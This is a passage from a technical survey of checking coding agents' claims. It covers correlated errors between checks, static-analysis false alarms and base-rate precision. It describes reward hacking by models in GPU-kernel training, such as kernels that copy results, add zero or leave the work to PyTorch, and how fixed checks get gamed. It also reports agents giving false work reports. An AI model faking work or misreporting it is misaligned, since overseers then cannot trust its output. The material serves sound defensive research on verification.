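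Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve mostly older models. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

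Language models that judge statements instead of writing code also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. Choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect false statements. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the models.

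A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Why a correlated check can still help

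A second check is still useful, even though these results rule out multiplying the two miss rates together. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, adding the weaker check halves the misses, from 5% to about 2.5%. Knight and Leveson likewise say of their own experiment that several versions may be more reliable than one, though by less than if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues tested this by letting every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Much of this success came from good programs outvoting a bad one. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and 10,296 groups contained at least two of these, so those groups couldn't fail either. Of the other 7,000 groups, which had two or three faulty programs, 1,548 (22%) still got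 every input right.

The evidence is thinner for reviews of finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models.

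A developer also doesn't have to combine checks of an agent's claim by vote. If one check finds that `timeout = LIMIT` overwrites the new value, the developer can look at that line and confirm the alarm, even if every other check passed the edit. One correct check is then enough, as it wasn't in the vote on Colombian law. But the developer also has to deal with every check's false alarms.

Combining methods that work in different ways should help more than combining two models. For example, a timed run catches case E, which slicing misses. But if both methods use the same query, a mistake in the query affects both. Suppose the user complained about slow downloads and somebody wrote a query about uploads instead. If the agent lengthened only the upload timeout, slicing would find a path and the timed run would measure 30 seconds, but downloads would still time out after 5 seconds.

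## How often program analysis raises false alarms and misses inert changes

An analyser can make mistakes even with the right query. A "no path" verdict refutes a claim only if the analysis is sound, and almost no analyser for ordinary software is. Livshits and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs without deliberate gaps.

They coined the word "soundy" for the usual compromise. A soundy analysis over-approximates most of the language, so at an `if` it follows both branches. For a few features that are hard to model, it ignores behaviour that could occur. One of these is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. A practical analysis may "pretend that eval does nothing" unless it can work out the text in advance. Tool builders could treat `eval` soundly by assuming that it can do anything, but the results would then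 be too slow to compute or too vague to use.

### One call, two possible errors

Python's `exec` also runs text as code. Suppose the program loads its local settings this way:

```python
LIMIT = 5
exec(open("local_settings.py").read())

def fetch(url):
    timeout = LIMIT
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

The agent writes `LIMIT = 30` in `local_settings.py` and correctly reports that requests now wait 30 seconds, because `exec` runs the new line and replaces the earlier value of 5. But if the analysis ignores `exec`, it finds no path from the settings file to the network call. The check then raises a false alarm, reporting as if proven that the change has no effect.

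A cautious analysis assumes the text can do anything, so it finds a path and passes the edit. But under that assumption, the text could also replace `print` with a function that changes how `netlib` behaves. In case D, where the 30 goes only into a log line, the analysis would then have to assume a possible path from the log line to the network call, and the check would miss an inert change that it could otherwise have caught.

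Someone who knows the project can prevent both errors by giving the analyser a rule, such as "this file only sets names in capitals". Without such a rule, the check should at least list the calls it ignored. A developer who reads "no path found, `exec` on line 2 ignored" knows to check that call first. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to be similarly open, because a paper may call its analysis sound except for certain features that nearly every real program uses.

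Neither false alarms nor missed inert changes are rare. The median Java call graph omits about one in nine of the methods that run, so the analysis can report that a working change is never reached. The average slice contains almost a third of the program, so an inert change can fall inside it and appear to have an effect.

### Paths that carry no effect

An analysis can also find a path in the code along which a value has no effect on the result. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) gives an example from Java. The expression `f ^ (f >>> 32)` combines the two halves of a 64-bit number `f` as part of computing a hash, a short number that stands for an object. If somebody changes `f` to a 32-bit number, the code still compiles. But Java treats a shift of 32 places on a 32-bit number as no shift, so the expression becomes `f ^ f`, which is always zero.

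The hash no longer depends on `f`, but a slice would still contain a path from `f` to the hash because the statement reads `f`. A slicing check would therefore accept a false claim that `f` affects the hash. A simple rule that compares the type of `f` with the size of the shift catches the fault, and Google fixed 31 instances of it while introducing the rule.

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, examined why an analyser finds misleading paths. They ran CodeQL, a widely used security tool, on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and reviewed 500 of its false alarms by hand. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL had missed a condition or clean-up step that made the path harmless, for example a check that a file is in a permitted folder before the program opens it. In another 29.4%, the path was in a harmless setting,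 such as test code or an administrator's tool.

In a check for inert changes, the same mistakes would cause misses instead of false alarms. An overlooked condition has the same effect as the overlooked cap in case E, and a path through test code resembles the function that only a test reaches. The percentages come from the ten CodeQL queries with the most false alarms, so they don't measure how often a check of agents' edits would miss an inert change.

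### The same check at two base rates

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common inert changes are, as well as on how good the check is. Nobody has measured how common they are among agents' edits, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a check catches 90% of inert changes, wrongly flags 5% of effective ones, and runs on 1,000 changes:

| | If 1% are inert | If 10% are inert |
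|---|---|---|
| Inert changes | 10 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 90 |
| Effective changes | 990 | 900 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 67% |

If p is the share of changes that are inert, r the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of effective changes that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The term "false-positive rate" can mean either the share of effective changes that the check flags, which is 5% here, or the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 85% in the first column. In surveys of developers, the term usually has the second meaning. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the check could flag no more than about 0.1% of effective changes if 1% of all changes are inert, or about 1.1% if 10% are.

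Running the check only on suspicious edits, such as those that tests failed to detect, can also improve precision. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu classed 11% of such undetected edits as inert. At that rate, about 69% of the check's alarms would be right if it performed equally well on undetected edits.

Language models that review code also reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates from measured error rates that 34.7% of rejected submissions would be correct if 10% of all submissions were defective, and 12.1% if 30% were. With a different set of labels for which code is correct, the 34.7% rises to 59.2%.

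Whether a noisy check is worthwhile depends on how much effort a false alarm wastes and how much catching an inert change saves. In the first column of the table, the check raises 5.5 false alarms for each inert change it catches, so each catch has to save at least 5.5 times as much effort as a false alarm wastes. In the second column, each catch has to save only half as much.

Some figures exist for the time spent on alarms and on false claims, though they aren't directly comparable. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each bug alarm. Yang and colleagues found that once a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The 12.7 minutes exclude the time users spent reading,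 testing and writing between the agent's answers, as well as any false claims that nobody noticed, which might cause much more trouble later. An alarm about an inert change may be quicker to settle than one of Tencent's, at least when it points to a single line, such as the assignment that overwrites the 30 in case C.

### How many false alarms developers accept

*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft. If 5% of a tool's results were false alarms, 90% of the developers would accept it. At 15%, 47% would, and at 20%, 24% would. When they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% preferred fewer missed problems even if the tool raised more false alarms.

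Google limits a check's false alarms according to how much its alarms disrupt developers. A check that can stop a program from compiling must have no false alarms, while for one that comments during code review, up to 10% of alarms may be false. Sadowski and colleagues say the 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first but has suited developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. At the two base rates, 85% and 33% of the illustrative check's alarms would be false, so it would exceed the 10% limit at both.

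Google calls an alarm an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing useful after seeing it, so even a correct alarm counts as false if the developer doesn't understand it. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported the alarm as a mistake because their text had as many placeholders as arguments. The alarm was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and they had used others. The reports stopped after the team added this fact to the message. An alarm about an inert change should likewise give a reason the developer can check, such as "line 8 overwrites this value", because "no effect" alone is easy to dismiss.

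Sadowski and colleagues note that a detector of unreachable code could hinder a developer who has temporarily disabled a block of code to find a bug, so such warnings fit better in code review. For the same reason, a check of an agent's edits should wait until the agent submits its work report.

Newer figures vary widely. At Tencent, 328 of 433 alarms about three common types of bug were false (76%). Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, reports that 3.2% of the 137 million issues on which it received user feedback in 2025 were false alarms. The issues users respond to may not be representative.

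*Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a paper from Amazon, explains that companies seldom publish precision and recall because nobody knows all the right answers for industrial code. Companies more often count the alarms that lead to a code change. That measure would be unreliable if the alarms went to a coding agent, which might change the code whether or not the alarm was right. Sonar warns that an agent forced to fix a problem that doesn't exist can introduce a real bug.

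A tool's false-alarm rate can also depend on whether it is counted per review or per comment. Gushchin (2026) announced in *Introduce Sashiko* that Sashiko, a language-model reviewer, would review every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment, so a larger share of individual comments could be wrong.

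The same distinction applies to work reports, which average nearly six claims in Yang and colleagues' data. If a check wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, about 26% of reports with six true claims will get at least one false alarm.

Who receives the alarms may also matter. Developers of the Linux file system ext4 ran a trial in which Sashiko's reviews went only to the patch's authors and the maintainer. The developers considered the false-alarm rate low enough, according to a message on the kernel mailing list (2026).

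### Failures that ordinary checks let through

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how many faults in generated code get past the checks that projects commonly use. They gave two language models tasks from ten open-source projects and collected 336 pieces of code. Their own tool compared each piece with the rest of its project. For example, it checked whether the project declared every setting that the code read, and whether every path through a function returned a value of the promised type.

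The tool reported 67 structural failures. Type checkers caught two, and tests and security scanners caught none. Most of these failures are not inert changes. In 12 cases, for example, the code reads a setting that the project never declares, which can crash the program. The 18 mismatches between files are closer to inert changes, because that category includes middleware (code that should run on each web request) that a project registers but no route uses. Mothukuri and Parizi don't give a separate count for unused middleware.

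The tool also reported 1,152 findings across 35 of 43 real projects written largely by AI. Only 16 findings concerned control flow, and two of those were dead code after a `return`. The low count doesn't show that dead code is rare, because the tool searches for unreachable code from the beginning of each function and so can't detect a function that nothing calls, as in case B.

Some of the 1,152 findings may be false alarms. The largest group, 474 findings, concerns imported packages that don't exist or that the project doesn't declare. For Python, the tool assumes that a package is imported and installed under the same name. But programs import PyYAML as `yaml`, for example, so a project that declares PyYAML correctly could still get an alarm. Mothukuri and Parizi don't report the tool's precision on the real projects.

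The evidence for the 67 failures is also uneven, because the researchers confirmed only 20 of them one by one. For the other 47, they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove false alarms, then reported results on the same data. Detectors tuned this way often do worse on new code. In the CodeQL study, for example, Sajadi and colleagues' refinements removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms they were designed around, but only 15.8% of all the paths and locations that the ten queries had reported. Part of that drop may come from a different mix of alarms, since one query about log messages produced a tenth of the 500 but 61% of the full set.

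The two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. A current agent that runs its code would probably notice a missing package. The study also doesn't measure recall, because nobody counted the failures that the new tool missed.

### A filter that works on only one path

Case r5362, in which an early `return` disabled a new filter, shows another way for a check to miss a fault. This is a simplified version with invented names:

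```python
def discover(branch):
    if branch.checkpoint:
        return [branch.checkpoint], set()
    return search_history(branch), main_branch_ids()

def sessions_to_offer(branch):
    sessions, hidden = discover(branch)
    return [s for s in sessions if s not in hidden]
```

The filter was supposed to leave out the main branch's sessions, but `hidden` is empty whenever the current commit contains a checkpoint. An ordinary slice merges the two `return` lines and includes `main_branch_ids()` as a possible source of `hidden`, so the check passes the edit.

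A path-sensitive analysis keeps the two branches apart and records the condition for each:

| Condition | Contents of `hidden` | What the filter can remove |
|---|---|---|
| The commit has a checkpoint | Nothing | Nothing |
| It has no checkpoint | The main branch's sessions | Those sessions |

The stricter data-flow analysis, which requires a use on every path, would flag this edit too. The path-sensitive result also includes the condition, so a developer can dismiss the alarm if the agent's claim doesn't cover that condition.

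The drawback is that the number of paths can double with every `if`, so twenty independent conditions in a row give more than a million paths. Practical tools therefore merge some paths or stop at a limit, and either can make them miss inert changes again.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar fault in a database task, r7156. The agent was supposed to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. But its code returned before adding the indexes if a table's key already combined several columns. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete."

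### A wrong unit needs a specification

Even a perfectly path-sensitive analysis would miss the wrong unit in case F, because nothing in the program shows which unit of time `netlib` uses. None of the techniques can detect the error without a specification, such as the library's unit or the wait time a test should measure.

A useful specification can be small. The first check Google added to its Java compiler concerned `checkNotNull(value, message)`, a call that stops the program with a message if a value is missing. Developers sometimes swapped the two arguments. The call then tested the message, which is never missing, so it succeeded even when the value was missing. The check could detect the swap because somebody had written down which argument was which. A similar rule for `netlib` could flag any timeout below 100 milliseconds. It would catch case F in every project that uses the library,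 but would also raise a false alarm in the occasional program that needs a 30-millisecond timeout.

The table shows the main techniques applied to all six cases. Each check starts by comparing the old and new files, which is enough to catch case A.

| Technique | A: no edit | B: uncalled function | C: overwritten value | D: log line only | E: capped value | F: wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
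| Text diff | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Dead-code detection | Caught | Depends on the entry points | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Liveness analysis | Caught | Missed | Caught | Depends on whether log lines count as uses | Missed | Missed |
| Slicing, with the timeout as criterion | Caught | Depends on whether the criterion leaves out unreachable calls | Caught | Depends on the treatment of exceptions | Missed | Missed |
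| Compiled output of a C version | Caught | Depends on whether the function is private | Caught | Missed | Depends on whether `LIMIT` is a known constant | Missed |
| Solver, comparing old and new timeouts | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Depends on the permitted limits | Missed |
| Timed run, comparing old and new waits | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Depends on the limit in that run | Missed |
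| Timed run, compared with the promised 30 seconds | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Depends on the limit in that run | Caught |
| Solver, given the promise and the library's unit | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

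## Systems that already reject code with no effect

Several groups already run checks of this kind automatically while training language models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that do heavy arithmetic, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip. The model receives a working program that uses standard routines from PyTorch, a neural network library, and must replace them with its own faster kernels. An evaluator compiles the new version, compares its output with the original's and measures its running time.

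The claim to check is always that the model's kernel now does the computation. The standard routine also gives the correct output, so a model can write a kernel, leave the standard routine to do the computation, and still pass every comparison of results.

Training can reward this. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A submission that fails to compile or gives wrong output earns nothing. If s is the speed relative to a strong baseline, a correct submission earns

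$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + s - 1.8)}}.$$

A submission that runs twice as fast as the baseline earns about 0.77. One that only calls the standard routine and matches the baseline's speed would still earn about 0.55, unless a separate check rejects it.

### Six ways to leave the work to the standard routine

Tehrani and colleagues found six such patterns in generated code. Each fails at a particular rung of the ladder:

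| Makora's name | What the code does | First rung it fails | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard routine instead of a kernel of its own | 1 | A, no edit |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel that nothing calls | 2 | B, uncalled function |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | 2 | B, uncalled function |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and ignores its result | 3 | C, overwritten value |
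| Identity kernel | Sends the standard routine's result through a kernel that copies it | 5 | E, capped value |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | 5 | E, capped value |

The fifth rung needs a small adjustment here because it normally requires the output to change, and a good kernel leaves the output as it was. It should instead compare the submission's output with the output when the kernel is skipped and its input passes straight through. The result would be wrong without a kernel that multiplies matrices, for example, but would stay the same without one that only adds zero.

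Makora's first defence is a static search. It parses the code into a syntax tree and lists the kernels, which carry recognisable markers. It then collects every name used in the class that the evaluator runs, and does the same for any function or class in the same file that those names refer to, until it finds no new names. If none of the names belongs to a kernel, the reward is zero. This is a coarser version of the reachability search for dead code, because it follows names rather than calls and ignores branches.

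The search rejects the first two patterns in the table. It passes a ghost optimization because the kernel's name appears in the code, though in a branch that never runs. It also passes the last three patterns, whose kernels do run. A submission that calls one kernel but never calls another also passes, because the search requires only one reachable kernel.

GPT-5 then checks the code that passes the search, using a prompt that lists the known patterns and includes a category for new ones. The search takes little compute and filters out code that has no reachable kernel before the model runs. The model can detect that adding zero has no effect, which a search for names can't do.

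Tehrani and colleagues give no detection or error rates for either check, and no results from training without the checks. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% on 264 problems, but that increase doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

They also had to repair some of the test problems, which came from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. In some of the original tasks, a program could give the right answer by filling in a constant or doing no computation at all, so testing its output couldn't reveal that the work was missing.

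### Banned words

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used a simpler method to train a model of that name. They gave zero reward to any submission that contained certain words:

- `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, which lead to PyTorch's standard routines, because the model had copied the original program;
- `try` or `except`, because the model had wrapped a faulty kernel in error handling that fell back on PyTorch;
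- `pass`, Python's empty statement, because the model had written an empty class that inherited everything from the original.

These filters also reject legitimate code. Error handling has many proper uses, and if the filter matches plain text, a comment containing "forward pass" would lose the reward. The rule against `torch.nn` must have had exceptions, because the instructions allowed the model to use parts of it, and a kernel that Baronio and colleagues present as a success uses some of them. They don't report how many legitimate kernels the filters rejected.

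A wrong rejection does little harm in this setting because the model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training step. In a software project, a developer might spend ten minutes finding out that a wrong rejection was about a comment.

### Permitted operations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, describe ATRL, a method that Huawei developed for its Ascend chips. The kernels are in Triton, a Python-based language for this purpose. Before compiling a submission, ATRL's verifier examines the syntax tree and rejects four kinds of code:

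1. The submission has no kernel, or only empty ones.
2. It has a kernel that `forward`, the function that the evaluator runs, never calls. The verifier follows calls through other functions in the same file, so a kernel may sit behind a helper.
3. PyTorch still does part of the computation.
4. Every kernel that `forward` calls is a placeholder, which does no arithmetic and stores only values that it has just loaded.

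The fourth rule uses a little data-flow analysis to catch the identity kernel. The third rule does more, because it lets `forward` call only kernels and a short list of operations that reserve memory or rearrange data. If nothing else in the program can compute the answer, correct output is good evidence that the kernels did. The third rule rejects a submission that ignores its kernel's result or uses the kernel only to add zero, because that submission has to get the answer from PyTorch.

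A list of permitted operations is stricter than Kevin's list of banned words, which covers only the names somebody thought to ban. But the permitted list rules out reasonable programs. `forward` can't contain a loop or do any arithmetic of its own, and the model can't keep a standard routine that is already as fast as possible.

Each rejection includes the broken rule and a suggested repair. Passing the stage accounts for only 0.02 of the maximum reward of 1.30, but verification stops at the first failure, so a rejected submission can't receive the rest.

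Zhou and colleagues tested one model with and without their complete set of tools, but didn't measure the effect of this stage separately. With the tools, the model's correct solutions rose from 49 to 71 of 100 on KernelBench's first level and from 7 to 34 of 100 on the second, but fell from 4 to 2 of 50 on the third. The tools also included programming advice and performance measurements, which may explain much of the gain. They don't report how often this stage wrongly rejects code or misses code it should reject.

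### Recording which kernels ran

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs each submission, records which Triton kernels start, and marks the submission as incorrect if none do. It tests the code in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training and one for ordinary use, because a model had written code that skipped the real computation in one of them.

This table compares how the three automatic checks handle Makora's patterns. Its entries are inferred from the published rules because nobody has tested the checks side by side.

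| Pattern | Makora's name search | Dr. Kernel's launch record | ATRL's syntax-tree rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Forgotten kernel | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Ghost optimization | Passes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unused output | Passes | Passes | Rejects |
| Identity kernel | Passes | Passes | Rejects |
| No-op kernel | Passes | Passes | Rejects |

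Of the four designs, only Dr. Kernel measures what its check contributed. Without the launch record, training stopped producing better kernels after about 50 steps. Liu and colleagues applied the check when they evaluated both versions, so fake kernels couldn't inflate either score.

While Liu and colleagues trained their larger model with the check, the share of fakes fell from about 20% to about 3% on KernelBench's second level. On the first level, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training required only that the text `@triton.jit`, which marks a Triton kernel, appear somewhere in the code. Liu and colleagues don't say how they counted fakes. If they used the launch record, these figures don't count kernels that run but achieve nothing as fakes.

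A kernel that does real but trivial work also passes the launch record check. One submission used its kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel took 0.014% of GPU time, so even an instant version would have saved almost no time. Its result affects the output, so the submission fails only on the sixth rung, which requires the change to be the promised one. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization". Small gains can be common. On the second level, 30.6% of AutoTriton's submissions were correct and at least as fast as the original, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

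To fix this, they measured the share of chip time that the model's own kernels take, added it to the reward, and excluded examples with a share below 30% from training. This substantially raised the number of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast. A slow kernel also takes a large share, so the measure is useful only alongside speed, which remained part of the reward.

In a better submission, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15% of the running time. The program used a standard routine for only one operation, a convolution, and that routine is very hard to beat. ATRL's third rule would reject this program, although it comes much closer to meeting the task's requirements than the program with the trivial sum.

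### Training against a fixed check

Baronio and colleagues explain why a rare shortcut can spread through a model's behaviour. Their training method compares each attempt with others at the same task, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a task is so hard that 15 of 16 attempts fail, and the last one copies the standard routine. Under their formula, the copy earns 1.3, and its score within the group is

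$$\frac{1.3 - 0.081}{0.315} \approx 3.9.$$

If eight of the 16 attempts had earned 1.3, each would have scored only 1. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut that is the only success almost four times as strongly as it reinforces each of eight successes. If a filter catches the shortcut, all 16 attempts earn zero, so the model learns nothing from the task instead of learning to copy. Baronio and colleagues also switched to a stronger starting model, which could solve more tasks properly.

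Blocking one shortcut still left others available. AutoTriton's training required a marker in the code's text, and the model sometimes wrote kernels that had the marker but were never called. Kevin's stronger starting model wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the compute-intensive ones to PyTorch, until Baronio and colleagues tightened the filters. Dr. Kernel used a launch record to check that a kernel ran, but the model could pass with a kernel that computed a trivial sum. A model can learn these shortcuts without intending to deceive, because training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward, including shortcuts the checks miss.

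This also makes a check's measured accuracy unreliable after training. Suppose 20% of submissions are fakes and the check catches 90% of them. At first, it rejects fakes that make up 18% of all submissions and misses the other 2%. Training discourages the patterns behind the 18%, but those behind the 2% still earn rewards and may become more common. Eventually the same check may catch hardly any of the remaining fakes. It would then reject few submissions whether or not fakes were still common, so researchers need a second check that wasn't used in training to find out.

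Later work supports this caution. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the benchmark's speed baseline and added hidden tests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the submitted kernels. This audit still found six confirmed cases of cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions, though that figure includes attempts to manipulate the timing as well as missing work. New kinds of cheating still appear, so people review every solution that might become a new baseline.

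Newer systems combine several checks. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) rejects a repair, even one with correct output, if the code around the kernel contains standard routines or if the kernel is never launched in the code. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) inspects the syntax tree before compiling. It also tells the agent to write real kernels, but doesn't rely on this instruction for enforcement.

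A coding agent can adapt to a check without training. In ATRL, the agent reads the reason for each rejection and tries again. Similarly, an agent that reruns a project's dead-code tool until the warnings stop may end up with code that passes the tool's checks without doing what the user asked. A developer can guard against this by withholding at least one check until the agent submits its work report.

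### Does a test program exercise the right code?

Li, Zhou and colleagues apply reachability checks to another kind of model-written code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026). Bug-finding tools produce many false warnings about Linux drivers. A precise analyser could rule many of them out, but it can't handle all of Linux at once. In their system, EVIDENT, a language model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the relevant part of a driver and runs it. The static analyser Frama-C/Eva then examines the harness. If it proves that the reported error can't happen there, EVIDENT drops the warning.

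The proof is useful only if the harness exercises the code in the warning. EVIDENT therefore checks three things first:

- Every number that an attacker could control keeps the full range of its type.
- The analysis reaches the operation where the reported error would occur.
- It doesn't skip an earlier step in the warning and still reach a later one.

One harness failed the third check because the model had left out a function that the driver was supposed to call. The driver switched to a fallback and still reached the reported operation, but without the data transfer that the warning was about.

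A real bug shows why the range of inputs matters. A driver rejected numbers above 16, then copied the accepted number into a smaller type and used it to fill a list of 16 entries. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but becomes 17 in the smaller type, so the driver writes past the end of the list. A model might reasonably write a harness that limits the input to between 0 and 16. The analyser would then correctly prove that the error is impossible in the harness, but the proof would not apply to the driver, which also accepts negative numbers.

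Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were mistaken. With GPT-5.5, they also tried versions that gave the model more control:

| Version | Mistaken warnings dropped | Real bugs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses input values; no harness checks | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs keep their full range; no harness checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full range and harness checks, but the model gives the verdict | 98 | 4 |
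| Complete EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

With the complete system, three other models dropped 78 to 98 mistaken warnings and, again, no real bugs. Without EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 dropped more mistaken warnings (123 to 127 across three set-ups) but also 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs.

Most of the improvement came from keeping the full range of inputs. With GPT-5.5, the harness checks saved only one more bug, so this comparison is weak evidence that they help. They mattered more with the weaker models, which wrote faulty harnesses for six real bugs and couldn't repair them. EVIDENT kept the warnings for those bugs.

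The checks lost none of the 40 bugs, but the true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%. All but one of the bugs came from the same detector, and Li and colleagues had developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses from a different model. The checks target accidental mistakes, not deliberate evasion. They show only that the analysis reaches each reported point, not that a value travels from one point to the next. On the ladder, they test whether code can run, but not whether its result reaches the promised output.

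### From kernels to ordinary projects

For all these systems, where execution starts and what to look for are known in advance. The kernel evaluators always run the same function and test the same claim, so an expert can write the check once and use it on thousands of submissions. EVIDENT gets this information from the bug detector, whose warning lists where a value enters, which steps it passes through and where the error would occur. A work report doesn't include this information, so somebody has to work it out for each claim.

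The kernel checks also apply to small, self-contained programs. ATRL follows calls only within one file. In an ordinary project, it would miss calls made through a framework or a plugin and so reject working edits.

Dr. Kernel avoids this problem by recording launches as the code runs. A coverage tool could record whether new code runs in any project, but somebody has to choose which action to perform during the recording. KernelBench supplies the inputs, but a check for the missing tooltip would have to open the page with the right chart and try the button.

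ATRL's list of permitted operations is the hardest part to transfer, because an ordinary program can legitimately do thousands of different things. It could still help check claims that new code has replaced old code, such as "all requests now go through the new client". The check can ban the old client and search for calls that still reach it. In Ma and colleagues' data table, a similar rule against duplicate code in the app could have exposed the dead library parts.

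Inert changes may also be much rarer in ordinary projects than fakes are in early training. At the error rates assumed in the earlier example, about 82% of rejections would be correct if 20% of submissions were fake, as at the start of Dr. Kernel's training, but only about 36% would be correct if 3% were fake, as at the end. A high share of wrong rejections is tolerable in training, where each one wastes one attempt out of many, but less so for a developer who has to read every alarm.

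## Program analysis compared with review by language models

In an ordinary project, somebody has to turn each claim into a query before an analyser can check it. Review by a language model (LLM review) seems to avoid this work. The model reads the code, and sometimes the agent's log, and gives a verdict in plain words. Published accuracy ranges from barely better than a coin flip to over 90%, largely because the studies set models different tasks:

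| Task | What the model reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a report against the log | The work report and the record of the agent's commands and their output | The report says the tests passed. Did they? |
| Judging whether code is correct | The request and the finished code | Do requests now wait 30 seconds? |
| Answering a question about a program | The code | Can the line `timeout = 30` ever run? |

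Program analysis is an alternative to language models mainly for questions about a program. It can't check most claims about the log, and it can check correctness only if somebody supplies a specification.

### Checking a report against the agent's log

Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a work report and the log up to that point, lists the report's checkable claims, compares each with the log, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpt and a reason. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claim that the researchers had found earlier, such as overstated success. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

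The counts in this table follow from the published percentages for 2,356 claims, of which about 484 were unfaithful:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Better instructions therefore removed two thirds of the misses and almost half of the false alarms with the same model. For example, the agent had reported "infinite scroll" for the list with a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, but given the plain prompt, the model found nothing clearly wrong.

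One false alarm involved an agent's report that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded in that directory. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally writes this file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't then checked that the file was there, which it could have done by listing the directory.

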